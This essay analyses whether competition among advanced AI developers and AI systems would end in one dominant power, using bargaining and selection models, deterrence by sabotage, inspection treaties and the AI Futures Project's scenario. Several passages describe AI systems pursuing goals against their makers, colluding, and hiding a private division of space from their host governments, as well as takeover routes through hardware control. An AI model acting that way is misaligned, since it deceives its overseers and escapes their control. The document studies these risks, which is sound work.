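Leading AI companies have recently lost their leads. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, looked at each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and the company then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

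OpenAI therefore had the faster pace to itself for about a year. At double speed, it gained one extra year of progress at the old pace, which was nowhere near enough to dominate anyone. If the next advance made progress seven times as fast and rivals again took a year to copy it, the leader would gain six extra years. So the record is reassuring about how quickly methods spread, but much less so about how large a lead a year's delay could create in future.

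By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23, 2026). The best models with public weights did about as well at cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. These comparisons cover only released models, so a company with a much stronger private model could look level with its rivals until it used that model.

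Rivals can also catch up by stealing a system's weights. Unity makes this theft more rewarding because the skills that let a million instances work as one agent are all in the same file. Copying it gives a rival as many AI engineers as its chips can run, instead of the one it would gain by recruiting a person. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies takes only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program.

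If a rival stole the leader's newest weights every three months, it would never be much more than three months behind, however good the leader became at improving itself. But with a fifth of the leader's chips, the rival could run only a fifth as many instances, and it would still lack the methods for building the next version. The leader could also use its AI to guard the weights. If the AI's defenses improved faster than the thieves' ability to break in, the thefts would stop when the lead mattered most.

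### Stronger than anybody, stronger than everybody

Millidge thinks there is a "big gap" between being more powerful than any one rival and being more powerful than all of them together, and that coalition politics takes place in that gap.

The size of the gap depends on how well the coalition works together. Let s be the leader's share of total power, and let c be the fraction of their combined strength that the others keep when they fight as allies. The leader is stronger than the coalition if s is greater than c(1 − s), which means

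s > c / (1 + c).

If the allies cooperate perfectly, c is 1 and the leader needs more than half of all power. If quarrels and duplicated work halve their strength, c is 0.5 and the leader needs more than a third. Suppose the leader has 40% and two rivals have 30% each. The leader would lose if the rivals cooperated perfectly, with a combined strength of 60%, but would win if c were 0.5, which would reduce their effective strength to 30%.

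So unity can still help produce a decisive advantage if the leader's opponents are less unified than it is. Three human governments allied against one AI that shares its plans instantly among a million copies might have a low c. If each ally also has a unified AI, c could be much higher than in past alliances. Millidge suggests that AIs might be able to read each other's internal states, which would make betrayal hard to hide, and might even merge instead of bargaining.

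An alliance also has to form in time. A leader with 40% could attack one rival before the other joined in. If it won and took over the loser's resources, it would have 70% against 30%, and the remaining rival would have no one to ally with. The allies have to see the danger early and trust each other to respond, which governments failed to do several times in the 1930s. The comparison also assumes that allies can combine their power. If the leader has a weapon that the others can't counter, having more allies doesn't help them.

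### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could try to prevent one another from gaining a dangerous lead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate them. This gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

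In the scheme Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state begins with espionage to find out what to target. Hackers or insiders can then secretly tamper with training data or weights, so that a model performs worse than its makers expected. The state can escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, then to missiles, and finally to wider hostilities. The victim can't easily protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, and that a bid for what they call a "strategic monopoly" would provoke an attack before it succeeded.

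A world with a few unified systems could stay multipolar for some time if each state expects that racing ahead would invite sabotage. Sabotage doesn't depend on whether the target's AI is one agent or many. It might even be easier against a unified system, because a secret change to one set of weights affects every copy.

Their own historical examples are less encouraging. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet worm damaged uranium enrichment equipment in Iran, which set back Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. A government that fears nuclear war may decide to tolerate a rival's AI project, particularly if nobody is sure how close the project is to success.

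Judging how close the race is may be the hardest part. A state can count a rival's data centres from satellite pictures, but it can't see whether the rival has a better training method. Published loss figures would help a little, and Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's give its competitors a better idea of where it stands. Loss alone could mislead them, since o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o with about the same loss. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to inspect projects on site and report only whether they break the rules, so that rivals could check on each other without learning secrets. They admit that this is speculative.

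Deterrence may also be too slow. Rivals need to detect the project, agree that it is dangerous, and act, which might take months. A self-improving AI might need less time than that to pull ahead. Sabotage is harder if the project already has AI good enough to defend its networks.

Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to reach whether or not anyone sabotages AI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can subdue others in most ways but can't stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. To prevent retaliation, the leader would have to find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down the missiles. They think AI might make this possible. Until it does, a state with a huge lead in AI would not be the only power if it had a nuclear-armed rival, although it might get its way on nearly everything else.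 Companies lack this protection because they have no nuclear weapons.

### Selection, and why one winning design is not one agent

Competition might also leave a single winner without anyone planning a takeover. Millidge asks why evolution has never produced an "uber-organism" that kills off all the others, and uses a simple model to show why we might expect one. In the model, a policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. Each policy's share of the population is proportional to exp(βS), where S is the policy's fitness, or success, and β is the strength of selection.

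For two policies with fitness 1.0 and 0.9, the better one's share is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.1β)).

With no selection (β = 0), each policy has half the population. At β = 10 the better policy has 73%, and at β = 100 it has more than 99.99%. Two equally fit policies would split the population evenly at any β, but under strong selection a slightly fitter policy takes almost all of it. Many people expect AI systems to face very strong selection, because owners can copy the best one quickly and delete the rest.

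In nature, however, an organism's fitness usually depends on what others are doing. For example, a successful predator depletes its own prey. Similarly, if nearly every bank used the same AI to catch fraud, criminals would focus on fooling that AI, and a bank with a different one would be safer.

Suppose that each policy loses fitness as it spreads. If x is the share of the better policy, let its fitness be 1.2 − 0.4x, and let the other's be 1.1 − 0.4(1 − x). When each has half the population, their fitness is 1.0 and 0.9, exactly as before. But once the better policy has 62.5%, both have a fitness of 0.95 and neither gains on the other. The outcomes are very different:

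| Strength of selection | Better policy's share, fixed fitness | Better policy's share, fitness falls with spread |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 73% | 58% |
| β = 100 | More than 99.99% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 62.5% |

Stronger selection now keeps the mixture stable, because it puts either policy at a greater disadvantage when that policy becomes too common. Some real populations cycle instead of settling down.

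The result depends on rivals being able to specialise against a common policy. If greater intelligence won every kind of contest, the better policy would lose no advantage as it spread, and the column for fixed fitness would apply again. Humans are a partial precedent, since we can't outrun a tiger or outfight a bear but have come to dominate both. Nobody knows whether greater intelligence would be as decisive between two AIs that are both far more intelligent than people.

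Even complete victory for one policy wouldn't by itself produce one agent. The model tracks how many systems follow a given rule, but not who controls them or whether they cooperate. If both sides in a war ran the same downloaded AI model, its share would be 100% and the war would continue. Millidge's favourite example is plankton, which are very diverse even though open water has few separate niches. If one species did displace all the others, the ocean would contain trillions of copies competing for the same sunlight. AIs would compete in the same way if their shared policy told each copy to gather resources for itself. To become one agent, the copies would also need a goal about the world instead of about themselves, and some way to coordinate.

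The model suits large populations, where failures disappear quickly, better than it suits a handful of states. A state that runs a slightly worse AI doesn't vanish, and it can usually protect its AI industry and copy the better design later.

### Is "a few" an unstable number?

Another argument is that even if no single AI takes over, a few could not share power for long. If one developer can't obtain superintelligence fast enough to shut out all its rivals, then three or four developers can't obtain it fast enough to shut out everyone else either. The world should therefore end up with one great power or very many, and Kokotajlo's ten minds would be a brief stage on the way to either.

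This argument has some force, because the things that prevent a monopoly, such as leaks, public weights and rivals who learn quickly, should also help the developer in fifth or fiftieth place. Open models already let many countries run something close to the best AI.

The best reply is that the argument confuses the leader's gap over its nearest rival with the leading group's gap over everyone else. If no one can monopolise superintelligence, the first gap is small, but the second could still be large. Suppose five developers reach superintelligence in months 0, 2, 3, 5 and 30, and a lead of 12 months is enough to be decisive. None of the first four can dominate the others, but each leads the fifth by at least 25 months. The world then has four powers, and an outcome with only one power or very many was never likely.

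The cost of staying at the frontier could easily produce a gap like that. If it takes 20% of the world's computing power, there is room for at most five developers, even if nobody excludes anyone by force. At 60% there would be room for only one, and at 1% for a hundred. We should expect a few developers if the share is between 10% and 50%, which is a broad range. AI chip ownership is already concentrated enough to make this plausible, though the cost of matching a given model tends to fall quickly after its release.

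A few powers can also keep others out together when none could do so alone. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Eighty years later, only nine states have them, although by the logic of the argument they should have spread to nearly everyone once that monopoly ended. Enriching uranium is difficult, and the nuclear powers, which couldn't disarm one another, had a common interest in stopping the next country. Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat AI chips similarly, with a licence for every sale, a record of every resale, and chips that can report which country they are in. They aim these controls at terrorists and rogue states, but the controls could also hold back middle powers that wanted their own superintelligence.

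AI would be harder to contain than uranium in one respect, because software can be copied. A power that is falling behind has a reason to publish its models' weights, since doing so hurts the leaders more than itself. Chinese companies already publish many of theirs. An agreement among a few powers to restrict AI would therefore last only as long as each expected to gain more from keeping it than from publishing its weights.

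## How rival unified systems could merge into one

Rival systems could create an authority strong enough to enforce an agreement between them, even when one would gain by breaking it. The multipolar world would then become a singleton by consent. The rivals have a good reason to do this, because a war would destroy things they could have shared.

### What both sides could gain from a deal

Suppose two unified systems are competing for everything of value in the world. System 1 would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take whatever survived, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. On average, fighting would get system 1 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original total and system 2 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. System 2 should prefer any deal that leaves it more than 0.32, so any split that gives system 1 between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than a war.

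The model comes from research on wars between states. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows that such a range of deals exists whenever fighting destroys part of what is at stake, even if both sides like taking risks or the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. The range in this example is 0.2 wide, which is the fraction that war would destroy.

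A system that gives up resources to avoid a war can end up better off than if it had fought. Suppose system 1 holds 0.4 of all resources and threatens war to get more. If system 2 raises that share to 0.48, system 1 no longer gains by fighting, and system 2 keeps 0.52 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from a war.

Systems made of copies might lose less from war, which would narrow the bargaining range. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but only by losing 90% of their own inhabitants to retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could rebuild its hardware with the spoils of war and restore its members from saved files, so the loss would be no worse for it than the routine deletion of copies. If a war destroyed only 2% of what the rivals valued, the range would run from 0.588 to 0.608. Both would still do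 better by making peace, but a small misjudgement could prevent it.

### Why rivals fight anyway

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders fight instead of settling, when both sides know that war will harm them. He finds two explanations convincing. Leaders have private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, and nobody can enforce the promises they make.

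Private information can remove the range of deals altogether. Suppose system 1 thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while system 2 puts system 1's chances at 0.5. System 1 will demand at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and system 2 will concede at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If d is the fraction that war destroys, no deal is possible once system 1's estimate of its own chances exceeds system 2's estimate of them by more than

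d / (1 − d).

That is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of everything, but only about 0.02 if war destroys 2%.

The systems can't settle the matter just by telling each other how strong they are, because a weak system would also claim to be strong. A system could prove its strength by revealing an unknown flaw in its rival's defences, but the rival would then fix the flaw.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same model to a conflict between AIs and people, and expects both sides to misjudge their chances of winning. A score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a probability of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and people can't see how AI systems arrive at their plans. Two rival AIs would have many of the same problems judging their chances against each other, though they might understand each other better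 than people understand either of them.

But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, which is probably long enough for each side to learn how strong the other is. Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

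It is harder to make credible promises when power is shifting. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of all future value, and system 2 is catching up so fast that system 1's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 within a year. System 2 offers a permanent even split, which both would prefer to war. But next year system 2 could demand new terms, and it would fight rather than accept less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, leaving system 1 with at most 0.36. If the coming year accounts for a tenth of all future value, then even if system 2 gave up everything for that year, system 1 would end up with at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.424. A war now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to system 1, so it attacks.

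Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain both preventive wars of this kind and wars over things that confer power, such as high ground on a border. Goldstein gives an AI's right to improve itself as an example of such a source of power. Any compromise that lets an AI improve itself a little also shifts power a little, so it undermines itself. Rivals who tried to divide the world's AI chips would have the same difficulty.

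Peace without trust also uses up resources. If rivals had to devote a quarter of their resources to deterring each other indefinitely, they would lose less overall from a war that destroyed a fifth of them. Bostrom likewise points out that arms races consume resources even if no war follows. A common authority could let the rivals avoid both war and an arms race.

### Inspection teams and treaties

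AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* compares commitment to a game of chicken in which one of two drivers speeding towards each other visibly throws out the steering wheel. Commitment can thus serve threats as well as promises, and *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* treats it as changing conflict as much as cooperation.

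In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the extreme case of a system that moves first and binds itself to refuse any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains. In the example with a range from 0.48 to 0.68, the gains are the 0.2 that war would destroy, so system 1 would get 0.678 of everything by moving first, and system 2 would get 0.322. If both systems bound themselves to such demands at the same moment, they could not reach a deal.

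Shulman proposes a more cooperative design for two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism. The states form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Each team runs inside a program that protects the copies from tampering and has code anyone can read. All the members check the same sensor feeds, and each has its own way of alerting the world to a violation. They can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to pass on hidden information. The teams are also regularly reset to an earlier saved version, so they forget what they have seen of the host's defences. Each state can therefore admit the other's inspectors without helping its rival plan an attack.

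The design would suit AI models, which are easy to copy and reset. But each side needs to be sure that its own copies are loyal and that the program does what its code suggests. Inspectors only detect violations, and somebody else has to punish the violators. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that detection is enough for some treaties, but not if the violator would gain such an advantage that it would no longer care how the others responded. A secret breakthrough in AI could be that kind of violation.

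For such cases, Bostrom proposes an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against its own signatories. Current governments would hardly trust one, but superintelligent signatories, or governments with superintelligent advisers, might be able to design it together and check its goals. Bostrom thinks this could happen very soon after machine intelligence arrives, since systems that will eventually reach an agreement have no clear reason to wait. He concedes that an agency able to enforce treaties on the vital interests of rival states would in effect be a singleton.

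Arrangements between rivals can fall well short of Bostrom's two conditions for a singleton, secure supremacy and control of matters such as tax and territory:

| Arrangement | Could it defeat any challenge? | Could it control tax and territory? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inspection teams | No, each side keeps its forces | No | No |
| An enforcer stronger than any one signatory | Not if several combine against it | Only while most signatories support it | No |
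| An enforcer stronger than all signatories together | Yes | Yes, unless its design prevents it | Yes, unless its design limits it to a narrow task |
| A successor that takes over both sides' chips and weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rivals therefore become one system when the enforcer no longer needs any of them. Until then, a signatory that changes its mind can leave, though it might suffer greatly for doing so. Shulman's teams could reach the same point if they grew. He suggests that copies of a trusted emulation could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and that scaling up the inspection scheme could join many superorganisms into a global singleton.

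### Merging two sets of goals

Rivals could also go further and build a successor that wants what both of them want. If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each system, the successor would choose whatever maximises

w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂,

where the weight w reflects how much bargaining power system 1 had. The old systems could then shut down, because the new one would pursue their goals for them.

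The weight given to a system's goals can differ from the share of resources they receive. Suppose each system's satisfaction rises in proportion to the resources devoted to its goals, and they agree on w = 0.58, the middle of the range from 0.48 to 0.68. The successor would then devote everything to system 1's goals, because each unit of resources adds 0.58 to the total when used for them and only 0.42 when used for system 2's. If instead each doubling of resources added the same amount of satisfaction, the successor would divide them 58 to 42. Two systems whose satisfaction rises in proportion to resources would therefore need to write a fixed split into the successor's instructions to ensure that both systems' goals receive some.

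Merging is most valuable when the systems' goals hardly compete. If system 1 places 90% of its value on distant galaxies and 10% on Earth, and system 2 does the reverse, splitting the galaxies and Earth equally would give each system half of what it wants. A successor that gave equal weight to both systems' goals would use the galaxies for system 1 and Earth for system 2, and each would get 90%.

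If system 1 handed all its chips to the successor first, system 2 could keep its own and take over. They could transfer chips in turn, 1% at a time, so that neither ever got far ahead of the other. But each would still need to verify the successor's goals, and without a reliable way to do so, it might fear that its rival had given the successor a hidden loyalty.

Beren Millidge (2026) thinks the ease with which AIs communicate and coordinate is creating the conditions for a new "major transition in individuality", biologists' term for events such as single cells joining to form animals. The comparison fits a successor that replaces its makers better than it fits a treaty, because cells in an animal can't normally leave. Millidge calls his essay wildly speculative.

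### A scenario with three systems

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines most of these ideas in one story. It is a variation on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and uses fictional companies. It illustrates how poles could disappear, but it is not evidence that they will.

In early 2027, three American companies are about a month apart. OpenBrain has the Agent models, NeuroMorph has Neuro and Elaris Labs has Elara. DeepCent, the leading company in rival China, builds Deep-1 from stolen Agent-2 weights.

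In October, China also steals Agent-4, OpenBrain's strongest model, whose long-term goals by then conflict with its makers'. Deep-1 has its own aims too. The two AIs form something like a "corporate merger", putting hundreds of thousands of instances of both to work throughout DeepCent, to make each depend on the other so that neither can gain by betraying the other.

Companies also merge. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, whose shareholders get 40% of the new firm, and the president later forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris. The US government has Agent-4 shut down, and DeepCent freezes its copies too. But Agent-4's weights become public, and more than a dozen countries that fear American dominance start running it.

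| Time in the scenario | Who runs the leading systems | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | OpenBrain, NeuroMorph, Elaris and DeepCent | Two states, or four companies |
| Late November 2027 | Elaris runs Elara-3, China runs Deep-2 (the renamed Deep-1), and other countries host Agent-4 | Three AI systems, two of them allied |
| End of 2028 | Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips | One authority |

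Counting states in late November would be misleading, because Deep-2 and Agent-4 no longer serve the governments that host them, while Elara-3 still serves the United States. By then, the "merger" of Deep-2 and Agent-4 looks more like an alliance. DeepCent has frozen Agent-4's copies, and the two AIs later bargain for separate shares, which a single system with one set of goals would have no reason to do.

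In December, after Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further AI progress, the three AIs negotiate directly. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, so they leave it to Elara-3. The three agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms treaty and this private division. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but the other two tell their host governments only about the arms treaty.

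The split is hard to justify with the simple bargaining model. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have about a 10% chance of taking over the world shortly before the talks. If Elara-3's side wins whenever they fail, its chance is 90%, and it should accept a quarter of everything only if war would destroy at least 72% of it. Elara-3 concedes in the scenario because, like the people it represents, it abhors mass death and dislikes risk. Its opponents don't share these attitudes, so they get more than their strength would suggest.

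Elara-3 could also soon become strong enough to defeat the others, so they could not rely on its promise alone. The treaty therefore begins by stopping the shift in power. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast links between the remaining chips, which makes training new models on them impossible. Over the next year, factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1.

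By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 probably meets both of Bostrom's conditions, because it runs on most AI chips and decides who gets which part of space. The world then has one authority, but the AIs under it keep their separate goals. Those AIs are only fairly sure that they gave Consensus-1 the goals they intended.

Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found it "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The scenario's author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He says he doesn't know whether this reflects something about the world or only his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

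### Rivals that agree because they are alike

Rival systems might also end up on the same side without much negotiation, because their developers had trained them in similar ways. Developers use much of the same internet text, and some train their models on the outputs of other developers' models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes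 become more similar as their abilities grow.

The 2026 results on how models behave together are mixed. Models from the same family did better together in Aharon and colleagues' guessing game, but the larger models in the Cooperative-Override tests cooperated with different models as readily as with copies of themselves.

Similar mistakes are not evidence of shared goals. Two models could misremember the same historical date and still work loyally for hostile governments. But similar reasoning could make it easier for rival models to reach a deal. Goldstein worries that AIs and people will disagree about who would win a war partly because they analyse evidence differently. Rival models that reason the same way should disagree less about who would win.

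Similarity could also affect whether systems keep a treaty that nobody can enforce. Suppose each of two systems gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that system gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a system thinks its rival will make the same choice as it does with probability r, its expected payoff is 3r from keeping the treaty and r + 5(1 − r) from breaking it. Keeping it is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

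Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. One system's choice doesn't cause the other's, and a system gains by breaking the treaty whatever its rival does. The 60% match on wrong answers can't be used as an estimate of r, because models have no reason to betray each other when answering test questions.

### The case against collusion

If AIs can bargain this well, they might also collude against the people they are meant to serve. Engineer Eric Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily prevent this among systems that answer questions. Collusion gets harder as the participants differ more in their abilities, knowledge and roles, particularly if some are auditors, competitors or testers who look for each other's flaws. It also tends to get harder as their number grows. Developers can easily arrange these conditions and have other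 practical reasons to do so.

A plan is harder to keep secret among more systems because one honest participant can expose it. If each system independently had a 10% chance of reporting the plan, it would stay secret 73% of the time among three systems but only 12% of the time among twenty. The similarity of today's models weakens this protection, because systems that learned the same habits from the same data might all report the plan or all stay silent.

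People who expect collusion reply that if twenty very intelligent systems would all do better by cooperating, it would be rash to assume they couldn't find a way. This is a serious objection to schemes that merely hope AIs won't cooperate. It is weaker if the systems do narrow, short tasks and have no stake in a common plan, as many would in Drexler's proposal. His argument against collusion applies less well to three unified systems, each with long-term goals and its own chips. Three systems can coordinate more easily than twenty, and systems that control armies don't need to keep their plans secret for long.

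Colluding AIs would still struggle to trust each other's commitments. Systems with different goals have no more natural reason to ally with each other than with people who hold chips, factories and weapons, and any of them may betray its partners once it is strong enough to win alone. A technique that let AIs bind themselves or verify one another's goals would remove that obstacle. But rival states would need the same technique for a trustworthy treaty, so if states could easily unite their AI systems by agreement, the systems could also easily collude.

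## How a world of many separate minds could end in a singleton

A merger between rivals starts from a few large systems. A world of billions of separate minds looks much safer from a single ruler. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The future will contain a huge number of minds, each with its own goals, memories and control over itself.
2. Such minds disagree about who should have power and how to use it.
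3. Because they disagree, no person or group can overrule all the others.
4. The world therefore has no single authority at the top.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. India has more than 1.4 billion people who speak hundreds of languages and vote for dozens of parties, but one government commands the army. Disagreement can even help a ruler, because opponents who don't trust each other can't act together. If all 100 of a tyrant's subjects want him gone, but each will rebel only after ten others have, no one will rebel.

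One can count top-level authorities by asking who could overrule each mind, then who could overrule that authority, and so on until nobody could. For today's eight billion people, these chains end at nearly two hundred governments. If every chain ended at the same authority, the world would be a singleton, however many minds it contained.

Over the long run, the number of independent political communities has fallen and their average size has grown. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the Earth had 600,000 such communities in 1000 BC. If roughly 50 million people were alive then, the average community had about 80 members, compared with about 40 million in the average state today. The 600,000 figure is a rough guess, and *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015) gives it for 3000 BC instead.

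### An institution that the minds accept

Minds that agree on little else may agree that someone should stop them from killing and robbing each other. Wendt describes how limited such an authority could be. Countries would keep control of education, taxation and culture, and could even keep their own armies. They would hand over only the right to decide when to use force, under a rule such as "no national level of violence without UN authorization".

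It is unclear whether a body with sole authority over force would be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition also requires control over matters such as tax and territory. Such a body could settle borders and collect taxes only if the armies obeyed it against their own governments. American soldiers have sometimes sided with their states and sometimes with the federal government. When eleven states tried to leave the United States in 1860 and 1861, their militias and many federal officers fought for their states. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers, and the Guard obeyed him.

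Creating the institution may be harder than keeping it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a state because life without one is dangerous. Wendt points out that this argument justifies obeying an existing state but doesn't explain how people who distrust each other would set one up. Whoever disarmed first would be taking a risk. The guards they appointed would be armed and might fear one another, with nobody above them to keep order.

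If minds can copy themselves, one mind could also gain control of a democracy by outvoting everyone else. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* noted that many people want everyone to be able to vote, almost everyone to be able to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. It will be hard to have all three once a mind can reproduce by paying for hardware. In an electorate of ten billion, anyone who could afford slightly more than ten billion copies would have a majority. Giving each family of copies one vote would solve this, but someone would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to deserve its own vote.

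### Control of the hardware

Whoever controls the chips that digital minds run on can pause, slow down or delete any of them, so minds as different from each other as people are could still have one ruler. A government can imprison a human dissident, but the owner of the hardware could run a digital one at a hundredth of normal speed, so that a year of politics would feel to the dissident like less than four days.

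This route needs no consent and very little violence, but the world's AI chips must have a single owner. Five American companies own most of them, and the US government could conceivably take them over, as it once took over the railroads. It still couldn't take over the chips in China and elsewhere.

The owner must also be able to use the switch without suffering too much harm. If the minds run the power stations and guard the data centres, pausing all of them would hurt the owner too. Pausing one in a thousand as a warning would do little harm, so the owner's power depends largely on whether the rest would stop work in protest. Organising a protest would be difficult if the owner could read all their messages. The owner would control humans only indirectly, to the extent that they relied on digital minds for food, money and protection.

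The historian Karl Wittfogel made a similar argument about water in the 1950s. He thought rulers in dry regions became despots because they controlled irrigation works that farmers couldn't do without. Later researchers found that local communities had run many large irrigation systems, so dependence on water didn't determine who ruled. The comparison may understate the danger from hardware, though, because computers, unlike thousands of canals, might be shut off from one room.

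### A police force copied from one mind

Copies of one mind could enforce the rules even if everyone else were a separate mind. Shulman imagines a military, bureaucracy and police force of billions of copies of one saved emulation. He thinks regularly replacing them with fresh copies would keep the force loyal, and that there might be one copy for every other resident. Such a force could stop anyone from developing weapons of mass destruction. It could also enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

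Human rulers have always depended on many people's willingness to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A force copied from one loyal mind would have no reluctant officers. It might also solve the problem of guards who fear each other, if each copy cared more about the job than about itself.

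If every resident had its own guard, and guards and residents needed similar hardware, policing would use half of the hardware. A country that did this would fall behind rivals that didn't. Random checks would need much less. If a guard watched each resident during a randomly chosen 1% of hours, policing would use only about 1% as much hardware as constant watching, and a plot that took 500 hours of work would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of going unseen, or about 0.7%. This assumes that the guards would recognise a plot when they saw one.

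Copies also tend to fail together. If a million officers each independently have a 1% chance of joining a coup, about 10,000 will join, and the rest can stop them. If a million copies all make the same choice, there is a 1% chance that they all join. Anyone who found an argument or trick that turned one copy could use it on the whole force.

The force Shulman describes could strengthen an authority, but it does less to explain how a single authority would come to govern the whole world. It benefits whoever holds the saved file, and rival governments could each hold their own.

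### One lineage displaces the rest

Competition could also reduce many kinds of mind to one. In Shulman's unregulated market, a slightly more productive lineage of emulations outbids the others for hardware. Suppose such a lineage starts with a millionth of all hardware and grows by 10% a week relative to everyone else. It would look insignificant for nearly two years, reaching 1% only after 97 weeks, but it would have half after 145 weeks and 99% after 193.

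Rivals might copy a lineage's methods or outlaw it once they noticed, and even a lineage with all the hardware would not be a singleton if its members fought over that hardware. The winner could also be another kind of AI rather than an emulation. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that a world of many emulations could still do AI research, so it might not stay multipolar for long.

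### A code that enforces itself

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code could spread without a ruler, and a simple model helps show when. People meet at random, and each trade is worth 1. Followers of the code trade only with each other, and following it reduces their earnings by 0.1. If a share x of people follow the code, a follower earns x − 0.1 on average and an outsider earns 1 − x. Outsiders gain by joining only if x is above 0.55. Below that, followers earn more by giving up the code, so a small group with a strict boycott would shrink.

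A milder code can spread from a smaller share of followers. Suppose followers trade with everyone but get a bonus of 0.5 when they trade with each other. If x is the share of the population that follows the code, a follower earns 1 + 0.5x − 0.1 and an outsider earns 1, so joining is better once x is above 0.2. But the milder code is also weaker, because when nearly everyone follows it, an outsider loses 0.4 by staying out, compared with 0.9 under the strict code.

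People don't meet at random, and rival codes can last side by side if most people deal with others who share theirs. Christianity and Islam both seek followers everywhere, but both split into branches that fought each other, and each has less than a third of the world's people. AI might make a code easier to enforce by making violations easier to detect, but it would do the same for rival codes.

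### Wendt's argument for a world state

Wendt argues that a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, is inevitable. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years to form.

One part of the argument is that states with no government above them compete to build better weapons and copy each other's, so wars between equals become more destructive. Eventually, no state can protect its people alone. Wendt doesn't think this is enough, because nuclear states may simply deter each other and stay independent, as they did in the Cold War.

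He therefore adds a motive from the philosopher Georg Hegel. People want recognition as well as safety, which means that they want others to accept them as people with rights, both as individuals and as members of groups. People without recognition will keep struggling for it, so any order that denies it to them is unstable. Wendt describes five stages:

| Stage | Relations between states | Why it doesn't last |
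|---|---|---|
| System of states | States recognise no rights in each other | Conquered peoples revolt, and equals wear each other out |
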